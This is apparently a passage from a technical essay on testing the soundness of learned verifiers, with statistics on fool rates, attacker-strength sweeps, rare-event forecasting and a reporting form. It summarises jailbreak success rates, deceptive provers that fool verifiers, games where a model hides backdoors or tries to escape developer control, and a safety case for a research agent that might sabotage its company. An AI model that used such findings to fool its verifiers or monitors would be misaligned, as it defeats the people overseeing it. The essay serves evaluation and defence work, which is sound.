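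Suppose f assigns class A to the noisy image with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, and an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean distance d. Whether g's output can change depends on the worst possible f, the one whose probability of outputting A falls the most. Cohen and colleagues show that this f separates A from the other classes by a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Only the noise in that direction matters, so the problem reduces to a single normal variable.

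Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. The boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image for f to answer A with probability p. The attacker moves the image a distance d toward the boundary, so the probability of A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above 1/2 as long as the expression in parentheses is positive, which means that the answer of g cannot change if

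d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. At worst, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability of A from 99 to 91 percent, and a change of length 1 lowers it to 63 percent. At length 1.16 the probability can fall to 50 percent, so the guarantee does not extend beyond that radius.

These lengths are measured on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues explain that a change of length 1 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than one level.

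The exact value of p is unknown, so the developer has to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues run f on 100,000 noisy copies of the image and calculate a lower limit for p that is wrong with probability at most 0.1 percent. To certify that p is at least 0.99, about 99,100 of the copies must receive class A. Even if all 100,000 do, the lower limit stays slightly below 1, so the radius for σ = 0.5 cannot exceed about 1.9.

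Within its radius, the certificate holds against every attacker, including one who has the model's weights and unlimited computing power. It applies to one image and one way of measuring changes. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier in the 2019 experiments was both correct and certified on 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5, and on 12 percent at a radius of 3. The larger radius required more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 percent.

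In practice, the system estimates g's answer from fewer samples and abstains when no class has a clear lead. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which may nearly tie the top two classes and make the system abstain most of the time.

### How far the comparison with verifiers goes

The limit on changes also lets testers count errors automatically, because a slightly altered picture of a truck still shows a truck, and so they know the right answer for every adversarial example. A prover, by contrast, can write any argument for any false claim, so testers need another way to establish the truth. If they use a model as the grader, its mistakes distort the measured fool rate. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders unreliable enough that they checked all their attacks by hand.

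Smoothing does not carry over to proofs for a related reason. A certificate that small changes to the input won't change the verifier's verdict is useful only if those changes don't change the correct verdict. In Hammond and Adam-Day's dataset, changing a few characters was often enough to make a correct program incorrect.

Failed automated attacks are also weaker evidence of robustness for text verifiers than for image models, because the attack is more likely to have been weak. Pixel values can change gradually, so gradient attacks can find adversarial examples with little compute, which also helps adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks were less reliable on language models and that people still outperformed them.

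Verifiers have some advantages over classifiers. A classifier normally has to choose a class, while a verifier can reject whatever it is unsure about, though this loses some completeness. An attacker can disrupt a smoothed classifier's service by forcing it to abstain, but a dishonest prover gains nothing by making a verifier abstain if abstaining counts as rejection. The verifier still has to recognize when it should be unsure, which the detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked failed to do.

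A verifier can also make random choices that the prover cannot predict, but the image defenses show that randomness alone is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues examined a randomized classifier that misclassified unaltered images with a probability of 5 to 10 percent per attempt. An attacker could submit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. A prover can do the same with a false proof that a randomized verifier occasionally accepts. Randomness gives a useful guarantee when each false claim has a known chance of being caught, as in Freivalds' check, and the number of attempts is limited.

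The largest advantage verifiers have over image classifiers is that their designers can decide what form a proof must take. A designer can require the prover to commit to its claim before the verifier makes its random choices, or to write every step in a formal language. An image classifier has to judge whatever picture it receives. Judges and reward models that accept free text are in a similar position, so the record of broken defenses is more relevant to them than to verifiers that require a strict format.

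## What failed attacks allow one to infer

When every attack on a verifier fails, a tester can still calculate an upper limit on the fool rate, but only for the attacker used in the test. To learn about stronger attackers, the tester has to raise the attack budget step by step and check that the attack was capable of finding a flaw. The tester can only forecast the fool rate for budgets too large to test.

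### Limits from a sample

Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts, each on a different false claim, and the verifier rejects them all. If the true fool rate is p, this result has probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9 percent for p = 1 percent. A higher fool rate would make the result even less likely, so the tester can report an upper limit of about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

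*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the general formula for n attempts without a success:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n).

Here α is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. For α = 0.05 and n = 300, the limit is 0.99 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simpler rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. With more than 30 patients, the 95 percent limit is about 3/n. By this rule, a limit of one in a million requires about three million failed attempts.

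If some attempts succeed, the tester can calculate a 95 percent interval for the fool rate. Its lower end is the rate at which that many successes or more would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which that many or fewer would. One of Zhang and colleagues' deceptive provers succeeded in 12 of 198 attempts, which gives an exact interval of 3.2 to 10.3 percent. Small samples give very wide intervals. In ordinary runs with a pair of Gemini models, Zhang and colleagues recorded only 8 wrong first answers, of which the verifier accepted 3 unchanged, so the interval for that false-acceptance rate runs from 9 to 76 percent.

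### What the interval covers

The interval applies to new problems drawn from the same source, with the same attacker and the same verifier. It does not cover harder problems or a different attacker. If the attacker is a trained model, it does not cover a second training run either. If five separate training runs all fail to produce a successful attacker, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance that a sixth run succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent.

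The formula also requires independent attempts. Suppose the tester makes ten attempts on each of 30 problems, and the attacker either always succeeds or always fails on a given problem. The 300 attempts then give no more information than 30 would, so the limit is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

Developers may choose the verifier's cutoff after seeing how it scored the attacks. If they set a single cutoff just above the highest of 300 attack scores, the fool rate exceeds 1 percent only if all 300 scores fell below the top 1 percent of the attacker's score distribution. The probability of that is 4.9 percent, so the limit still holds, although the higher cutoff will reject more true claims. The limit can fail if the developers divide the problems into ten topics with 30 attacks each and set a separate cutoff just above the highest score in each topic. There are again no successes in 300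 attacks, but a new attack beats the highest of the 30 earlier scores in its topic with probability 1/31. The expected fool rate is therefore 3.2 percent, more than three times the calculated limit.

Reusing test problems to choose between versions of a verifier has a similar effect. Suppose 20 versions each have a true fool rate of 1 percent and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one version rejects all 300 attacks is 63 percent, and the developers will choose such a version. They can correct for the choice by dividing α by 20, which raises the limit to 2.0 percent, or they can test the chosen version on new problems.

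Wrong labels shift the whole interval. If 6 of the 300 claims labeled false are actually true, and a flawless verifier accepts only those 6, the interval runs from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. Adding more problems would only narrow it around the wrong value. Missing successful attacks has the opposite effect and makes a flawed verifier look safe. If the tester's grader overlooks 30 percent of successful attacks, zero recorded successes in 300 support an upper limit of 1.4 percent, not 1 percent.

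### The average problem and the worst one

These limits apply to the attack's average success rate across problems. Three hundred failures on 300 different problems are compatible with an attack that always succeeds on some problems, as long as those problems make up less than about 1 percent of the source. To establish a 1 percent limit for each of 198 problems, with 95 percent confidence that all the limits hold, the tester would need about 825 failed attempts per problem, or 163,000 in total. The result would apply only to those 198 problems.

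In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much a single attempt per problem can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them, and used a judge model to classify which replies were harmful. For each request, they compared one reply, built from the most likely token at every step, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

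| Model | Requests with a harmful reply in one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes may explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 percent of the requests, even if every reply were harmless. The figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made this mistake less often on Olmo's replies, but its error rate may differ between models.

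The wording of a request mattered too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. A limit established for one wording of a problem may therefore not hold for another.

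Angell and colleagues estimated these small probabilities by importance sampling. They drew replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, and counted each harmful reply with the weight

w = (probability of the reply under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

If the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 100,000 samples and the altered model gives it once in 100, each occurrence in the altered model's samples counts as 1/1,000. Harmless replies count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the estimate can be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply.

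Newer methods try to reduce the computation such estimates need or make them easier to check. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and shifts effort toward unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a way to score estimates of probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is infeasible. A tester could use these methods to measure how often an ordinary prover fools a verifier, but the result would depend on the prover and the source of problems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that its estimates for 12 models varied substantially with the model and the source of prompts.

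### Raising the attacker's budget

In an attacker-strength sweep, the tester measures the fool rate at several budgets. The simplest design multiplies one resource by a constant factor, such as ten, from each budget to the next and holds the other resources fixed. At each budget, the tester tunes the attack on practice problems and then counts successes on problems reserved for the test.

| Resource | Example levels | Precaution |
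|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | Count every query to the verifier, including those made while preparing an attack |
| Training steps | 100, 1,000, 10,000 | Train several attackers at each level |
| Prover's capability relative to the verifier's | Several provers against one verifier | Check that weaker provers can write plausible solutions |
| Access | Verdicts only, scores, weights | Try attacks that do not use gradients at every level |
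| Human hours | 1, 10, 100 | Record the number and skill of the participants |

The access levels correspond to those of Nasr and colleagues, who distinguish attackers that see only a model's final output, those that also see its scores, and those with full knowledge of the model. To show why testers should count queries, they cite a well-known automated attack that makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a single finished attack.

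The tester can calculate the fool rate at smaller sample budgets from the largest one. Suppose c of n samples for a problem fool the verifier. The chance that at least one of k samples, drawn at random from the n, is among them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 1,000 samples, the chance for k = 100 is 19 percent. Averaging over problems gives the fool rate for every budget up to 1,000.

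A sweep should reach the largest budget that a real attacker might use. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a GPU cluster can break a defense in 24 hours, the defense lacks the kind of security that cryptographers get from hard computational problems.

### A strong verifier or a stalled attacker

A low fool rate at every level may still reflect a weak attacker. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a medical study finds no adverse events, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

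A positive control measures how thorough an attack is. The tester plants a known flaw in a copy of the verifier and runs the same attack with the same budget. Suppose the attack finds the planted flaw on 60 percent of problems but fails in all 300 attempts against the original. The 95 percent upper limit on its success rate against the original is 0.99 percent. For a deterministic verifier, dividing this by 0.6 gives a limit of 1.7 percent on the share of problems with a flaw that is equally easy to find. If the attack finds the planted flaw on only 2 percent of problems, the limit is about 50 percent.

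The real flaws may be harder to find than the planted one, so the tester should plant several of varying difficulty. For example, ordinary solutions might trigger the first flaw once in 100 samples, the second once in 10,000 and the third once in a million. An attack that finds only the first two provides little evidence about whether the verifier has real flaws as rare as the third.

Different attacks can fail for different reasons, so the tester should try several unrelated ones. The overlap between two attacks' successes also helps to estimate how many vulnerable questions both missed, in the same way that ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Zhang and colleagues' two deceptive provers succeeded on 12 and 18 questions, with 3 in common. The first prover found 3 of the second's 18, or one in six. If it also found one in six of all vulnerable questions, there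 were about 72, of which the two provers together found only 27.

This estimate assumes that the two provers succeed independently. If both tend to succeed on the same easy targets, the true number is probably higher. An overlap of 3 is also too small for a precise estimate. Even if all 198 questions were equally vulnerable, an overlap of 3 or more would occur about 8 percent of the time.

An attack may also succeed only after a long period without progress. Suppose a training run has the same chance of finding an exploit at every step. If one run fails for 8,000 steps, the limit in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the tester can rule out with 95 percent confidence only attacks with at least an even chance of succeeding within about 1,850 steps. Five failed runs of that length raise this figure to about 9,300. The tester should therefore continue some runs well beyond the point where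 the curve flattens and restart others from different starting points.

### Extending a curve

A sweep invites the tester to extend its curve to budgets that nobody has tried. Suppose the fool rate is 0.1 percent at a budget of 100, 0.4 percent at 1,000 and 1.6 percent at 10,000. It quadruples with each tenfold increase, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

F(b) = 0.1% × (b/100)^0.602.

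The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 4. At a budget of 1 million, two tenfold steps beyond the data, the line predicts a fool rate of 1.6 × 16, or about 26 percent. One step further it predicts 102 percent, which is impossible, so the line must bend somewhere. Other curves fit the same data:

| Budget | Straight line | Curve that levels off at 100% | Curve that levels off at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
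| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 26% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 million | 102% | 64% | 5% |

The last curve would be right if only 5 percent of problems had a flaw that this attack can find. The first three rows don't distinguish it from the other curves.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If the tester used 1,000 separate problems at each budget, the three rates represent 1, 4 and 16 successes. Even if the straight line is the right model, a standard fit to these counts gives a 95 percent interval for the forecast at 1 million that runs from about 4 percent to over 100 percent.

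The curve describes only the attack that produced the data. A better attack, such as one that succeeds on 30 percent of problems at a budget of 100, can invalidate the forecast.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more information than a count of successes. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model shows an undesired behavior. Even if the behavior never occurs in a test, some queries may have a probability of one in a million and others one in ten thousand. Their method uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how high the maximum will be among many more queries:

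1. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides the reason for a straight line. For many kinds of distribution, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Their line implies that

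−ln(highest probability among n queries) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants from the fit. Suppose the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The negative logarithm falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. With 10,000 queries it should fall to 6.1, which means a probability of about 0.2 percent, and with 100,000 queries to 4.1, or about 1.7 percent.

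Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits one distribution to all the queries.

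The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The main tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation. In a smaller test with sampled replies, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates in place of the specific text. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests and used 30 percent to predict the highest risk among the rest. If a share F of queries has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the random division made the test easier because nearly every one of the remaining requests had a rewording in the 30 percent.

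Both methods assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model, so their forecasts do not cover the attackers who matter most for soundness. Such forecasts also miss isolated flaws. If the verifier accepts a single false proof per claim, and the prover's chance of writing it is practically zero every time, the tester will measure only zeros and have no trend to extrapolate.

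### Forecasting repeated attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what happens when an attacker makes many attempts on the same problems. Each problem has its own success probability, so easy problems fall early and progress then slows. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of problems that survive N attempts is approximately

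survivors(N) = survivors(n) × (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts already made. The constant α, which here has nothing to do with confidence levels, depends on how many problems have success probabilities near zero. If 40 percent of problems survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 percent survive 1,000 and 10 percent survive 10,000. The success rate therefore bends toward 100 percent.

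Feng and colleagues tested this with 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method that assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate had an error of 12.04 points. It treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as permanently safe.

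The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM beat a simpler one on the first attempt, but the simpler attack overtook it by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, the simpler attack had succeeded on 92.6 percent of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2 percent.

These predictions extended only tenfold beyond the data, and each fit applies to one attack, target, judge and set of requests. The beta distribution also implies that attacks eventually succeed on every problem. If a verifier is sound on some problems, the forecasts would therefore be too high at very large budgets.

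### Wider gaps in capability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) varied the capabilities of both sides. Pairs of language models played four games in which one model tried to evade the other, called the "guard", whose role is much like the verifier's. In Debate, a judge had to pick the right side of an argument. In Backdoor Code, the guard looked for a hidden malicious change to a program. Mafia is a party game about finding a secret opponent, and Wargames simulated an AI system's attempt to escape its developer's control.

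Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400)),

so equal ratings give 50 percent and a 400-point advantage gives 91 percent. They then compared these ratings with general capability, measured by the models' ratings on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

One proposal is that skill at a game is flat below some level of general capability, then rises with capability, and is flat again once a player has mastered the game. If all the provers in a sweep came from the lower flat range, the fool rate would not increase and the verifier could look robust, even though somewhat stronger provers would start to fool it.

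In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often, but mainly because more of their malicious changes worked. Among the changes that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. A tester who varies prover capability should therefore record separately how often the prover produces a valid attack and how often a valid attack fools the verifier.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often a chain of models could successfully oversee a much stronger model. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and a chain of three steps that each have an 80 percent chance of success has a 51 percent chance overall. For a total gap of 400 points in general capability, the best chains had estimated success rates of 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0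 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance.

Engels and colleagues calculated the rates for these chains from lines fitted to single games, without running the chains themselves. They assumed that the lines never level off. Their attackers were instructed to deceive but not trained to, so trained attackers would probably do better. The results show that how well oversight works depends strongly on the task, but the individual percentages are rough.

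### Why a fool rate needs a date

F*(b, t) is the highest fool rate that any attack known at time t can achieve with budget b. For a frozen verifier, this number can rise over time but not fall, because old attacks keep working and people, and now AI systems, add new ones. Against one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025, a language model trained to write attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time. In tests by Feng and colleagues, another such model, Jailbreak-R1, succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on at least 98 percent of requests within 1,000 attempts, according to both judges.

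AI systems have also found new methods of attack, such as Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme in 2026. People still play a large part. Nasr and colleagues, for example, chose the method of attack for each defense themselves. But language models that write attacks improve along with other language models, so an attacker with the same budget gets stronger each year. A 2 percent fool rate from a 2024 test is still a lower bound on the verifier's soundness error, but it is no longer a good estimate of what an attacker with the same budget could achieve in late 2026.

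## How a soundness result should be reported

If a company announces that its verifier is "98% sound," the figure could describe very different test results. It could be the verifier's accuracy. A verifier that accepts 890 of 900 correct solutions and 10 of 100 incorrect ones rules correctly on 980 of 1,000, but it still accepts one wrong solution in ten. The figure could also mean that one attacker fooled the verifier on 2% of false claims, in which case the reader needs to know what the attacker could do and how many attempts it was allowed. In the textbook sense, it would mean that no prover could get any false claim accepted with probability above 2%, which no such test could show.

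### A reporting form

| Entry | What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, prompt, runs per claim, cutoff, date frozen | The result covers later versions or other settings |
| Problems | Source, number, method of selection, earlier use in training or tuning | The rate also holds for harder problems |
| False claim | For example, a wrong final answer or any faulty step | A verifier that rejects wrong answers also checks reasoning |
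| Truth labels | Who or what decided, and the estimated error rate | Errors in the answer key are errors of the verifier |
| Attackers | Every method tried, including those that failed | Nobody could do better than one chosen attack |
| Knowledge and access | Verdicts, scores or weights; limits on submissions | Resistance to outsiders implies resistance to insiders |
| Budgets | Queries, training steps, model size, human hours | A cheap attack's failure rules out expensive ones |
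| Results | Each attack, the strongest one, and all of them combined | An average over weak attacks describes a strong attacker |
| Completeness | Share of correct solutions accepted at the same cutoff | A verifier that rejects nearly everything is good |
| Intervals | 95% intervals, number of separate training runs | Small differences between verifiers are real |
| Sweep | Fool rate at each budget | The rate has stopped rising |
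| Positive controls | Success against planted flaws | A failed attack was a capable one |
| Certified bound | The proved limit and its assumptions, or "none" | A measured rate is a guarantee |
| Date | When testing ended | The rate still describes current attackers |

For the access entry, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers know everything about a defense except a few small secrets. Each secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers that a verifier draws anew for each claim meet both conditions. A verifier's weights fail the first, since replacing them means training a new verifier. A judge's prompt may fail the second if the judge's replies reveal the criteria in the prompt.

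The limits on submissions also determine what would refute the result. If the developers claim robustness only for solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, a successful attack with 50,000 tokens is worth knowing about but does not refute their claim. Carlini and colleagues point out that without stated limits, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The combined result is the share of problems on which at least one attack succeeded. It can be much higher than the strongest attack's success rate, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' two deceptive provers.

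A report should list a certified bound separately from the measured rate, because the two may cover different things. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates them for a system that protects a language model from instructions hidden in its input. Ordinary program code decides which actions the system may take, and Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot change those decisions, assuming nobody has compromised the code or the operator. Shkolnikov measures, rather than proves, how well the defense keeps such text from influencing the model's written answer. The defense held in 94 percent of cases on a test set and 87 percent under adaptive attack, and it reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about 4 percent.

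### The claim rewritten

With invented results, a full version of the company's claim might read:

> Version 3.1 of the verifier, frozen on 2 November 2026, gives one deterministic verdict per solution, using a score cutoff of 0.80. Testers drew 500 problems at random from a named collection of competition problems that neither developers nor attackers had used before. A claim is false if its final answer is wrong, whatever the reasoning. Two mathematicians checked the answer key and every false claim that the verifier accepted. The first attacker was a language model prompted to defend wrong answers, with access to the verifier's scores. When it submitted one solution per problem, the verifier accepted a wrong answer on 2 percent of problems (95 percent interval: 1 to 4). The rate was 3.8 percent with 10 solutions, 6.8 percent with 100 and 12 percent (9 to 15) with 1,000, and it was still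 rising. The second attacker, a prover trained for 10,000 steps with access to the verifier's weights, succeeded on 11 percent (8 to 14) with one solution per problem. At least one attack succeeded on 18 percent of problems (15 to 22). At the same cutoff, the verifier accepted 92 percent of 500 correct solutions (90 to 95). In tests on copies of the verifier with planted flaws, the trained prover exploited an easy flaw on 96 percent of problems and a hard one on 35 percent. The testers trained only one such prover and did not recruit human attackers. The soundness error has no proven bound. Testing ended on 27 November 2026.

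The company's 98 percent figure came from the weakest attack reported in this statement. A customer who lets users submit 1,000 solutions should expect a determined user to succeed on at least 12 percent of such problems. The verifier is deterministic and accepted some false proofs, so its soundness error is 1 and the original claim is false under the textbook definition.

Few people will read three paragraphs on a product page, but a single sentence can contain the main facts: "Attacks tried by 27 November 2026 fooled the verifier on 18 percent of 500 competition problems, at a cutoff where it accepts 92 percent of correct solutions."

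### When the better verifier changes

Budgets and completeness need their own entries because either can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on every problem, verifier A accepts each false proof independently with probability 1 percent. Verifier B accepts every false proof on 3 percent of problems and none on the rest. With one submission per problem, A has the lower fool rate, 1 percent against 3 percent. B's rate stays at 3 percent with more submissions, but A's rises above it at the fourth submission, to 3.9 percent, and reaches 63 percent at 100 submissions.

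For completeness, consider two verifiers whose developers chose different cutoffs. Verifier C has a fool rate of 2 percent and accepts 70 percent of correct solutions. Verifier D has a fool rate of 5 percent and accepts 95 percent. C looks safer. But suppose that for each verifier, the scores of false and correct solutions follow normal distributions with the same spread. Moving the cutoffs then gives these fool rates:

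| Correct solutions accepted | Fool rate of C | Fool rate of D |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 17.5% | 5.0% |

D is better at every level of completeness, and C had the lower published rate only because its developers set a stricter cutoff. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve for any defense that can reject inputs. The table assumes that the attacker submits the same solutions at every cutoff. An adaptive attacker might change them, so testers should repeat at least the strongest attack at each cutoff they compare.

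### Existing checklists and ratings

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist, written after many image defenses had been broken, already covers most of the entries about attackers, but it needs two changes for verifiers. First, testers following it raise the limit on image changes until the attack always succeeds, which must happen eventually because the attacker can replace the entire picture. A sound verifier withstands attacks at any limit, so testers need positive controls instead to show that an attack works. Second, the checklist needs an entry for truth labels, which are rarely in doubt for slightly altered pictures but can be the weakest part of a test on free text.

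Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically. They write that a useless defense could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defenses do not. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), added after the checklist appeared, illustrates the problem. Its entry for accuracy on unaltered images is "We reported." Its entry for the threat model lists components that the defense lacks, such as a detector, but not the attacker's goals, knowledge or capabilities. Asking for numbers makes such answers harder to give, though developers can still report numbers from weak attacks.

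The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards, offer a way to compare attacks that use different resources. Evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. In the general scheme, an expert counts for 6 points, up to a month of work for 4, and sensitive design information for 7. An attack that needs all three scores 17 if it uses standard equipment and easy access, which add no points. That score is in the "moderate" range of 14 to 19. A product resists attackers at a given level if the evaluators find no workable attack within those attackers' reach.

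Learned verifiers would need a different pass mark, because most can be fooled occasionally with very little effort. Testers could instead report the lowest score at which the fool rate exceeds, say, 5 percent. They would also need to separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, as smart-card evaluators do. A prover may take a month to train and then write a successful false proof in seconds. The point values are also based on expert time being scarce, which is less true now that AI agents can do much of the work.

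Government guidance is more general. A 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which gives testers common terms for the access entry. The same year, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It asks developers to state their requirements first, then collect evidence, plan for reassessment after release, and explain why the evidence is enough. For a verifier, stating requirements first would mean choosing an acceptable fool rate, which neither document sets, before the test.

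### What a soundness figure supports in a safety case

An acceptable rate depends on what the verifier protects. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate, the protocol in Guan and Hou's experiment. The argument has four main claims:

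1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game, where neither could gain much by changing its behavior.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

A measured error rate for the judge supports one premise of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has each line of argument judged. They need to show that the debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process mostly gives true answers. The process can give mostly true answers only if human judges make few systematic errors. Experimenters can test this in trial debates on questions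 with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

The proposed system contains a learned verifier, a model that imitates the human judges. The model's departures from human judgment need a separate limit. Fool rates from strong attackers would be relevant here, although Buhl and colleagues mainly suggest testing whether the model is capable of deliberate deception. They expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, so testers should also report how often the same false claim passes repeated runs.

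Even with a perfect judge, the first claim would remain unproven, because the debaters might avoid strategies that training would otherwise reinforce. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. They also give no evidence that small errors in the debate won't change its final answer. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The fourth claim can depend heavily on the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before the company resets it, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 bad actions is less than one in a million at an error rate of 1 percent, about 2 percent at a rate of 2 percent, and about 50 percent at a rate of 3 percent. The argument therefore needs an upper limit on the error rate, which a fool rate does not provide. An agent that coordinates its errors would also violate the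 assumption of independence.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment because they mostly justify a system after its development. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case covers the system's whole life. By that standard, a verifier's developers would have to decide in advance when to repeat the attacks and what fool rate would make them withdraw the verifier.

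### Independent testing

Developers who attack their own verifier have a reason to stop early, so a report is more credible if outsiders ran some of the attacks. In October and November 2026, two laboratories announced terms for outside evaluators to work on site. The assessments mostly concern how AI models behave, but some also cover monitors. A monitor is a verifier if it is trained to judge whether a model's actions are harmless.

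Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR publishes its own results, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team of six to remove certain sensitive findings.

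OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

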